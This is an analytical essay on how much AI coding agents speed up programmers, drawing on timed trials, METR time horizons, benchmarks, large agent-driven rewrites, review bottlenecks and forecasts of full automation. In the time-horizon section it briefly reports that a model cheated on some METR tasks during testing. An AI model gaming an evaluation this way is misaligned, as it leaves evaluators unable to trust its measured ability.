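How much the tools speed up a programmer probably depends most on how well the programmer knows the code. A repair might take 50 minutes for someone who has maintained a project for years and 120 minutes for a newcomer. If either of them needs 60 minutes to instruct an agent and check its work, the newcomer finishes in half the time and the maintainer takes 20% longer. In practice the maintainer may check faster, but also has more to explain. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics* cites an observation of 19 developers using Cursor. Their main obstacle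 was that the agent lacked their unwritten knowledge of their own projects. Engineers seem to use agents more where they lack such knowledge themselves. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of spending on coding agents, they describe much of their use as work in unfamiliar code or technologies, or jobs they would otherwise have put off.

Writing a request and reading the answer take a few minutes even for a small job, so the tools save little time on a five-minute fix. They can save more time on a long task, but a long task also gives the agent more chances to misinterpret something and the reviewer more to read. The freelancers' task of writing a server was long enough to be worth delegating and simple enough to check by running the server. METR's tasks were of similar length, but they were in large existing programs, where a change that works in one place can break something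 elsewhere.

Measuring time instead of output also changes the answer. If developers complete 26% more tasks in the same working week, each task takes about 21% less time, assuming the tasks haven't become smaller. Counts of code require stronger assumptions. At Anthropic, contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates from this that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. This assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the estimate. Outside the AI companies, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a cumulative rise of 180% in commits among GitHub developers who had moved to autonomous agents. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found with data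 from 718 firms that such gains only partly reach finished software.

Studies are hard to compare because they rarely measure the same things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the literature, and a typical study uses five of them. They conclude that coding assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a single figure for their effect in all contexts.

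### Why programmers misjudge their own speed

Programmers outside METR's first group also felt faster than they were. Thomas notes that in the three-week trial that found no measurable change, 84% of participants reported positive changes in their daily work. Those changes may have been real, since a tool can make work more pleasant without making it quicker, but people easily mistake more pleasant work for faster work.

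Programmers also misjudge the time saved because they don't do the same task both by hand and with AI. They compare the time they remember spending with a guess at how long the task would have taken the other way. Fifty lines appearing on the screen are also far more noticeable than the prompts, rereading and small corrections. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 67 engineers described what had lost them time. About half mentioned wrong or poor output, including code that looked plausible, 21% mentioned prompting and steering, and 18% mentioned verification, which some said could take longer than the tool had saved. The survey's question on hours saved covered only the respondent's own tool, so it left out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material.

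A third source of error is that tools change what people choose to do. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April. The median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR attributes the difference to people using AI for things they would never have done by hand, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. The dashboard might have taken days without AI, so building it in an hour counts as a large gain in speed, though it may hardly matter to the project.

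Even the value figures are probably too high. METR's own staff, who know how wrong the participants in the first trial were, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined the seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

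Looking back, the survey's respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025. METR's first trial was running that month, and its experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, working at about 0.84 times their normal speed. The comparison is rough because the respondents were different people and were asked about value, but it shows how survey respondents can report a gain for a period in which a timed trial found a slowdown.

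Surveys still have some value, though. If people still overrated their speed by the same factor as in early 2025, when they felt 1.25 times as fast but were actually 0.84 times as fast, the threefold gain would shrink to about twofold. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured whether the error has stayed the same size. Surveys also help show where the time goes. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and by the second round 82% reported spending less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of six activities on which the average respondent did not report saving time, and developers' time shifted noticeably towards checking.

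Researchers can examine records of the work instead of relying on memory. METR (2026) took 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimates came to between 1.5 and 13 times the time the staff actually spent. The transcripts cover only tasks that people chose to give to the agent, and the time without AI is still a guess, made by a model instead of the programmer.

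### Whether checking cancels the saving

Premise 2 is not true in general. The freelancers and the developers at three large firms used autocomplete tools whose models made many mistakes, but they got more done, even allowing for the wide margins of error. The gains were clearest on small, new programs and, at the three firms, among recent hires.

In METR's first trial, experienced maintainers working on their own code lost time with the tools of early 2025. For similar developers using the agents of late 2025, the best estimates are savings of 4% and 18%. These are probably too low because some tasks are missing from the data, but neither is large enough to rule out no saving. There seems to be no published randomised result yet for professional programmers using the agents of 2026 on their own code. Developers' refusal to work without AI is strong evidence that they value the tools, but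 it can't replace a measurement of time saved, since the maintainers in the first trial thought they were saving time when they were losing it.

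## What coding models can do alone, and whether progress is levelling off

The last step of the dilemma depends on capability levelling off, which could mean three different things. Peak ability is the hardest task a model can complete. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on work of a given difficulty. Delegation is the range of work that people hand over without reading the result. Programmers' jobs depend most directly on delegation, which can keep growing after peak ability levels off, because people trust a model with more tasks when it makes fewer mistakes. Peak ability could also keep rising without more delegation, if models fail so unpredictably that somebody still has to check every answer.

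### The time horizon

METR, which ran the speed trials with open-source developers, also tracks models' peak ability with a measure called the time horizon. It collects software tasks, records or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each, and has models attempt them. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR can fit a curve of success against human working time. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours has even odds of completing a task that would take a person five hours. The model may need far less time than that, and it will still fail some ten-minute tasks.

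METR (2026) estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth has been faster since. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made in January, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra, who works at METR, expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours.

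METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, the top of the range Cotra had thought likely.

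These numbers have become less precise as the models have improved. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only 5 tasks out of 228 in the earlier suite that take people 16 hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the times for the rest. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, the measure can't distinguish a good model from a much better one, so a graph of the results could flatten even if the models were still improving.

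Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, about 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a sound measurement.

### From a horizon to work nobody checks

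Even odds are no use to an employer who wants to stop checking. For that purpose METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter, and how much shorter depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the 50% horizon and k is the steepness. With k = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. With k = 0.5, it is a sixteenth. Both values of k are for illustration only. The table applies them to horizons close to those of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

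| 50% horizon | 80% horizon, k = 1 | Success on a one-hour task, k = 1 | 80% horizon, k = 0.5 | Success on a one-hour task, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 75 minutes | 83% | 19 minutes | 69% |
| 12 hours | 3 hours | 92% | 45 minutes | 78% |
| 40 hours | 10 hours | 98% | 2.5 hours | 86% |

In the earlier break-even example, a programmer should stop checking an ordinary one-hour task once the model gets it right about 97% of the time. On the steeper curve, a model with a 40-hour horizon has just passed that point. On the shallower curve, a model needs a horizon of about 1,050 hours, or six months of full-time work. If horizons double every 3.6 months, growing from 40 hours to 1,050 takes about a year and a half. So people who agree on a model's headline horizon can still disagree about whether programmers will have anything left to check.

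METR's tasks also suit models better than most work does, because software can usually score the results. The November update added some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

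### Benchmarks, and code that maintainers accept

Most public claims about coding ability rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically scored tasks. In HumanEval, an early benchmark, the model writes a single function from a short description, and leading models were scoring above 90% by 2024. Its successor, SWE-bench, uses 2,294 problem reports from twelve Python projects. For each report, the model has to find the relevant files and write a fix that passes tests it can't see.

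*Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) reports that the best SWE-bench scores rose from under 2% in October 2023 to 49% with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 72.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 78.4% with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The later scores are for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of clearer tasks that did not exist in 2023, so they are not directly comparable with the first. *Design a Coding Agent* gives a higher score for Claude Opus 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, 87.6%. Some of the early rise came from better software around the model. Researchers at Princeton reached 12.5% by giving an existing model simpler commands for searching and editing files.

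Bhati describes the rise as roughly an S-curve. Every successful benchmark ends in one, because a percentage can't go above 100, so the shape alone doesn't show the plateau that Akita sees in it. The failure rate is more informative near the top. It fell from 27% for Sonnet 4 to either 22% or 12% for Opus 4.7, depending on which score is right.

Maintainers rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that had passed the tests, because of poor quality or broken conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of METR's research. If that rate held for Opus 4.7, maintainers would accept between 39% and 44% of its attempts, well below the 65% needed to make checked use worthwhile in the earlier example. The rejection rate may be out of date for newer models, and a rejected solution may need only small repairs.

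Microsoft has published the best record of what happens when maintainers choose the tasks and can ask for changes. Its .NET team used GitHub's autonomous coding agent for ten months on a codebase of 14 million lines that much of the company's own software runs on. The agent proposed 878 changes, and maintainers accepted 67.9% of the ones they had decided on, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft's own staff and 79.7% for outside contributors. They later reversed 3 of the agent's 535 accepted changes, or 0.6%, about the same as the 0.8% for all other accepted changes.

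The monthly acceptance rate rose from 42% in May 2025 to 72% in December, then stayed between 70% and 72% until March 2026, while the best models were improving quickly. The team chose which tasks to delegate, so agents may have become more reliable without raising the acceptance rate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and a team gives it equal numbers of each, for an overall rate of 70%. A better agent succeeds on 95% and 60%. If the team trusts it with more hard work, so that seven tasks in ten are hard, the overall rate is 70.5%.

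Microsoft didn't classify tasks by difficulty over time, so this explanation remains possible. It is consistent with the rise in the number of tasks from 87 in December to 196 in February. The acceptance rate also understates the agent's usefulness. In one case, the agent carried out a request to reject an odd pattern in text searches, and had to alter existing tests to do so. The engineer saw from the altered tests that the old behaviour was deliberate, so he closed both the change and the request. He estimated that the agent had saved him several hours.

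### Two rewrites

The largest jobs that companies have given to agents are rewrites of existing programs in a new language. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one from May. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and its 535,496 lines were written in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Mistakes in managing memory had caused many of Bun's crashes, and Rust's compiler rejects most such mistakes. Sumner created Bun, now works for Anthropic, which bought it, and used an unreleased Anthropic model for the rewrite.

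The port from Zig to Rust took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig construct should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on 3 of the 1,448 files, the agents translated the rest. One copy wrote each piece, two others that saw only the change looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The first attempt went wrong within about two minutes because agents working in the same folder ran commands that interfered with each other's work. Sumner had the instructions changed and restarted the work. The finished translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents fixed before starting on the failing tests.

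Sumner did almost none of the typing, but he watched the output throughout and read a lot of the code alongside the original. When the agents kept making the same kind of mistake, he changed their instructions to stop it and left them to fix the code. Before merging, he confirmed the tests were really running. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

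The new version had 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer did. One came from a line of code that looks almost identical in Zig and Rust. Zig runs the command inside a certain kind of check in every build, but Rust removes the whole check, including the command, from the version that users receive. As a result, a feature that worked in developers' own builds broke in the released version.

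Kelley (2026), who created Zig, objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that passing the tests was not enough to guarantee a million lines that people had not reviewed. Kelley asks why, if the tests were good enough for that, they had let so many bugs into the old code. The 19 regressions show that the tests did miss bugs. Still, a port has an easier standard to meet than a new program, since it only has to behave like the old one, and the Rust compiler now catches many of the memory errors that the tests had missed. Anthropic has shipped Claude Code on the new Bun since June, and Willison notes that a stable release of Bun has followed.

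In September, GitHub finished a larger rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agents. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, maintains that a job of this size wasn't affordable before agents. The rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14 and a half weeks. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that it took about $120,000 of AI use and three weeks of Toub's time, while Toub estimates that a whole team working without agents would have needed a year or two. The team replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases during the work. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 separate changes, with human review.

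GitHub advertised the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues reviewed the changes and built the parts that connect the new code to other languages. But nobody read all 800,000 lines, and the team relied on tests and partial review to ship them. At 500 lines an hour, reading them all would take 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks, nearly three times as long as the whole project.

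Both projects suited agents unusually well. In a rewrite the old program serves as the specification, so an agent can check it to find out what the new one should do. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Sumner's method needs an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will go. Many companies have none of these. The rewrites are good evidence that people now delegate enormous jobs to agents when the result can be checked, but they are weak evidence about new products.

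### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in delegating ordinary work to AI, but Claude's share of the work there depends heavily on what is counted. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, according to its filing to sell shares to the public, Infobae reported in October (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). Engineers there increasingly direct and review its work. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

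The gap between 90% and 26% roughly reflects the difference between writing code and deciding what to do. The second figure is much less reliable because it rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the company was about to sell shares when it published both. Even so, unless the ratings are badly wrong, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests that what people delegate has not levelled off.

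### Reasons to expect a stall

The most common argument for a stall is that reliability improves more slowly than peak ability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) break reliability down into whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes with small changes in its surroundings, fails predictably, and limits the damage when it fails. They found that recent models had become much more capable but only slightly more reliable. Predictability matters a lot to the dilemma because it affects how much of an agent's work a programmer has to check. If an agent fails one time in ten, the programmer has to check everything it does unless the failures always come on the same kind of task.

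Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar case from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Other forecasters converted a general index of benchmark scores into METR-style horizons. At an 80% success rate, those estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict.

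Naam's comparison is a strong objection to reading METR's chart as a forecast of real work. Part of the gap may come from different tasks and standards of success, and the conversions from an index that Naam criticises add their own error. Even slow growth would mean that models are still improving. People can also raise reliability without changing the model, as Sumner did with reviewing agents and tests, though this uses more AI for each task.

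Unclear requirements are a better reason to expect people to stay involved. An agent can't look up an answer that the customer hasn't decided on. The Microsoft team found its agent excellent at carrying out well-specified changes but relatively poor at designing solutions. An engineer gave up on one request, about which built-in Windows function to use for a calculation, after more than 20 rounds of revision. METR's result on designing tests also supports this. However, agents make it easier to try ideas, which helps people find out what they want. Engineer's Codex describes a team that tried out ideas from its backlog for a week and found several worthwhile improvements to its product. People still chose which results were improvements, so trying ideas this way makes deciding quicker but doesn't remove the need for it.

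Large old codebases look like a weaker obstacle than many programmers expect. If age and size were the main problem, the agent should have done much better in Microsoft's newer and smaller projects. It didn't, at least not consistently:

| Project | Lines of code | Kind of project | Agent's changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| .NET runtime | 14.2 million | Decades old | 67.9% |
| C# compilers | 9.5 million | Decades old | 74.7% |
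| Aspire | 2.3 million | New in 2023 | 64.8% |
| Protocol toolkit for C# | 0.1 million | New in 2025 | 77.3% |

Each team chose its own tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it shows no consistent disadvantage for old code. The kind of task seems to matter as much. daily.dev's summary of the same data gives acceptance rates of 84.7% for removing or tidying code and 54.5% for making it faster. Written instructions also helped a lot. Microsoft attributes much of the early rise in acceptance to learning what to assign and how to describe it.

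The hardest objection to answer concerns long-term quality. Developers train coding models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts. This works well when a test can check an attempt in seconds. Nobody can check that quickly whether a design will still be easy to change in two years, so models get little training in it. Projects also seem slow to fix such problems, judging by those that Liu and colleagues found still in place in AI-written code.

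There is little evidence on the other side. Microsoft's low rate of reversals is encouraging, but people reverse a change when it breaks something, and seldom because it makes the code slightly worse. Sumner reports that the Rust version of Bun feels as easy to work on as the old one, but that is to be expected of a close translation, since people had already settled the design. Code quality could plateau for years while every benchmark score kept rising, and few people would notice until maintenance costs rose.

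Akita bases the case for a plateau on the resources left for larger models. A related worry early in 2026 was that the rapid growth since 2024 came from a one-time shift of computing power into reinforcement learning. If so, growth in the time horizon should slow in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November 2026, but the measure is now so imprecise that a modest slowdown would be hard to see.

### Forecasts of full automation

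In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because of AI. The forecast therefore depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for a single company.

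Three days later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. He changed his forecast in large part because AI had progressed so quickly in mathematics. But computers can check answers in mathematics, so someone who thinks the real obstacle is unclear requirements has less reason to accept his forecast.

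In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. These forecasts cover AI research or work in general, and programming could be automated sooner because so much of it can be checked. None of the forecasters expects the lasting halt that the dilemma requires. Even if AI could not do the whole job until 2040, a programmer who is 30 now would be 44 by then.

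## Why more code has not brought as much more finished software

Even when an employer can trust the code, somebody still has to specify, review and maintain the software. Premise 3, that such an employer needs no programmer, would hold if writing code were the whole job. If the other stages go no faster than before, they become bottlenecks that limit how much software a team can finish, however quickly it produces code.

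### How much instant coding would save

Suppose a job takes ten hours and the programmer spends three of them writing code. If a tool wrote the code instantly, seven hours of work would remain, so the programmer would finish 1.43 times as fast. In general, if coding takes a share f of the time and becomes k times faster, total speed rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

| Share of time spent coding | Coding twice as fast | Coding ten times as fast | Instant coding |
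|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 61% | 1.44 | 2.22 | 2.56 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

In the 30% row, a tool that codes ten times as fast already raises overall speed to 1.37 times the original, close to the limit of 1.43. After that, a better model can hardly help unless it also speeds up other parts of the work.

The limit on the overall speedup from coding agents depends on which tasks count as coding. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) cites a 2019 study of about 6,000 developers at Microsoft, who spent about 15% of a typical day writing or reading code. If agents speed up only that work, the limit is 1.18 times. But the same developers spent 14% of the day debugging and 8% running tests, and agents now do much of that too. Counting all three raises the share to 37% and the limit to 1.59 times. Meetings took another 15% and email 10%, and it is hard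 to say how coding agents affect either.

Some programmers could still lose their jobs under this formula, because at a speed of 1.43 an employer could get the same software from 70% of the hours. Whether employers then cut hours or order more software depends on how demand responds to the lower price.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues followed the gains from one stage to the next, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. Developers there group their commits into a pull request to ask colleagues to review a change and merge it into the project. From time to time they publish a release, a numbered version for users.

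The researchers compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. This kept undetected AI users out of the comparison group. The table shows how much more the adopters did about five to seven months after they started.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
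| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

Demirer and colleagues add together the effects of each kind of tool, because people who take up a newer one usually keep using the older ones. On that basis, commits rose by about 40% with autocomplete alone, 140% with autocomplete and interactive agents, and 180% with all three kinds of tool. The number of projects rose by about 50%, and releases by 30%.

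So the pass-through, meaning the share of a gain at one stage that reaches finished output, was low. Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases makes it look slightly lower than it was, because only the first figure includes autonomous agents, which could not publish releases themselves. Without the agents, commits rose by 145%, and the rise in releases was still only about a fifth of that.

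The percentages average each developer's increase, so they are a poor measure of growth in the total amount of work. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. The least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits with interactive agents, and the most active quarter made 62% more. People also tend to adopt tools when they are about to be busy. Measured by the same method, adopters of Docker, a packaging tool without AI, made 23% more commits in the long run, so part of the AI effect may also come from this timing.

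A count of releases does not reflect how much each one contains. If developers now put more into each version, the 30% is an underestimate of what users are getting.

Apple's app store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser more than doubled over a similar period. But the total use of each month's new releases in their first three months did not rise in either store, or in Google's store for Android phones. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be poor. Or people may have only so much time to find and try new apps, in which case customers' attention is one of the bottlenecks, and better coding tools can't do much about it.

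### How strongly the stages depend on each other

The simple formula assumes that the stages of work combine in fixed proportions. In practice, a team can partly make up for scarce review time with more code, for instance by having agents write more tests. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. The higher σ is, the more easily plentiful code makes up for scarce human effort.

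Demirer and colleagues put σ at 0.25, which is low. With two inputs of equal weight, that value gives

Y = (½A^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

where Y is finished software, A is the AI-assisted input and H is human effort. The exponent −3 is (σ − 1)/σ. The equal weights are only for illustration.

If A and H both start at 1, Y is 1. Raising A by 180%, to 2.8, while H stays at 1 reduces the A term to ½ × 0.046, or 0.023, and leaves the H term at 0.5. Their sum is 0.523, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.24, so output rises 24%. If A grew without limit, its term would approach zero and Y would approach 1.26. On these assumptions, no coding tool could raise output by more than 26%, and a 180% increase in A already brings nearly all of that gain.

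That ceiling is very sensitive to σ:

| σ | Output gain when A rises by 180% | Output gain when A is ten times as large | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 155% | 700% |

The three rows are fairly close for gains of the size seen so far, but they differ widely in the long run. A modest error in σ would turn a long-run ceiling of 26% into a doubling, so the estimate deserves some caution. Demirer and colleagues chose σ, along with a weight of 0.75 on the output of the preceding stage, to fit the autocomplete figures for six stages, and they call the model highly stylised. Starting from 228% more lines of code, it gives 55% more files, 30% more commits and 9% more releases, close to what they measured.

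Holding H fixed is also unrealistic, because people who spend less time coding can spend more on everything else. If human effort rises by 10%, output in the example goes up by 36% instead of 24%. The extra effort adds 9.5% to output with the tool, compared with 4.5% without it. So as long as the later stages need people, better coding tools make an hour of work there more productive, which is roughly the reverse of premise 3.

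### Inside companies

Open-source projects are not typical employers. Chen and Stratton had records from January 2021 to March 2026 for 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks engineering teams' work. They used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares changes at firms that have just adopted a tool with changes over the same months at firms that haven't adopted it yet. This works if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because the adoption date depends a lot on how long a firm's security and legal approval happens to take.

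After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. These gains are much smaller than those on GitHub, at least partly because a firm counts as an adopter even if many of its engineers hardly use the tool. To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted the tickets that teams close once a piece of work is live, and the larger "epics" that cover a whole feature. Both rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from zero. The data rule out a gain above 12%, so at most about half of the rise in pull requests turned into finished work.

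Larger tickets could have hidden a bigger gain, just as larger releases could on GitHub. To check, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each ticket would take an engineer, and the average predicted time did not change.

One explanation is that code review holds up the work. After firms adopted AI coding agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Reviewers apparently had more code to read and found more problems in it.

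Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at the firms. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment or 13.8% in engineering jobs. A firm with 100 engineers could still have lost 13 of them without contradicting the engineering figure. The result makes mass replacement by March 2026 unlikely, but moderate cuts remain possible.

### The review queue

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers and almost 200,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

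The firm reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. He et al. can link a roughly 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the researchers can't determine how much of it AI caused. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

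The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The company kept up by moving much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

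The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, which suggests that the missing human reviews had not been catching many serious faults. But as at Microsoft, a low rate of reversals is weak evidence against slow decay in the code. He and colleagues had no data on defects, outages, ease of maintenance or what the extra code did for customers.

So review is a bottleneck partly because companies choose to have people read the code. A company can change that, but it is unclear what it would give up. *Let’s talk about LLMs* cites a 2026 report by CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests for software teams. About 30% of attempts to merge a change into the main version now fail, the worst rate in more than five years, compared with a recommended 10%. For a team that merges five changes a day, that means one extra failure a day, or about 250 hours of repairs a year if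 each takes an hour. However, the tests caught these faults, and things other than AI may have changed over the year.

*The Final Bottleneck* argues that writing code used to be the bottleneck, contrary to what sceptics often say. Writing a change took longer than reviewing it, so teams whose members did both never felt the need to program more slowly. Now review queues overflow, and the open-source project OpenClaw has more than 2,500 pull requests.

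Programmers can write code faster without finishing more software if review holds them up. For example, a team of four might work 32 hours a day in total and take three hours to write each change and one to review it. The team then finishes eight changes a day and spends a quarter of its time reviewing. If agents cut the writing time to half an hour but the team still reviews for eight hours a day, it still finishes eight changes. If people move from writing to reviewing until the two stages balance, the team finishes about 21 changes a day but spends two thirds of its time reviewing. Although coding was the slower stage, speeding it up does not increase output until people spend more of their time on review, and few of them will enjoy doing that.

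### Why the outer stages might stay slow

The idea that coding is the lesser part of the work is much older than AI tools. In a 1986 essay, "No Silver Bullet", the computer scientist Fred Brooks divided the difficulties of software into accidental and essential ones. Accidental difficulties come from the tools, such as having to manage memory by hand. The essential difficulty is working out precisely what the program should be, which for Brooks meant specifying, designing and testing the idea. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade. Removing every accidental difficulty can't make the work ten times faster unless those difficulties take up more than nine tenths of all effort, as the last row of the first table shows.

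*Let's talk about LLMs*, by a web developer, applies this to language models. Brooks also suggested planning for coding to take one sixth of the time on a software task. If that is right, instant coding would make the whole task 1.2 times as fast.

The arithmetic is correct, but it is conclusive only if AI removes nothing but accidental work. Agents already write tests and propose designs, which Brooks counted as essential work. The two big rewrites gained more than tenfold, but they still fit Brooks's scheme surprisingly well because translating a finished program is almost entirely accidental work.

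In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor update the argument with their "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI shrinks the middle layer, where people design and write the code. Narayanan and Kapoor think that better models alone will not be enough to automate the outer layers, deciding and delivering.

Surveys of working time didn't give them a reason, because knowing that developers sit in meetings doesn't explain why AI couldn't do the work done there. So they turned to engineers' own accounts of their work and found three bottlenecks. People have to decide what to build, verify what they deliver and be accountable for it, and understand the code, the business and its surroundings deeply enough to do both. Wladawsky-Berger agrees and compares software with bridges and aircraft, where rushing the requirements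 usually creates bigger problems later.

This describes how software teams work now, but it is less reliable as a forecast. Engineers have a stake in which parts of their job a machine could never do, and they have been wrong even about their own speed. Accountability may well remain a human job longer than the other two, since customers want somebody to answer for a failure, but one person can be accountable for a great deal of software.

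### Whether AI will speed up the other stages too

In a note on *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, the programmer Simon Willison reports that AI also helps with deciding and verifying. He agrees only about the third bottleneck, and believes the value of the work still depends on how well the person understands the problem and the agents' solution. Willison is one unusually expert user, but the company with the doubling target supports his point about verifying, since it handed most of its first-line checking to AI within a year.

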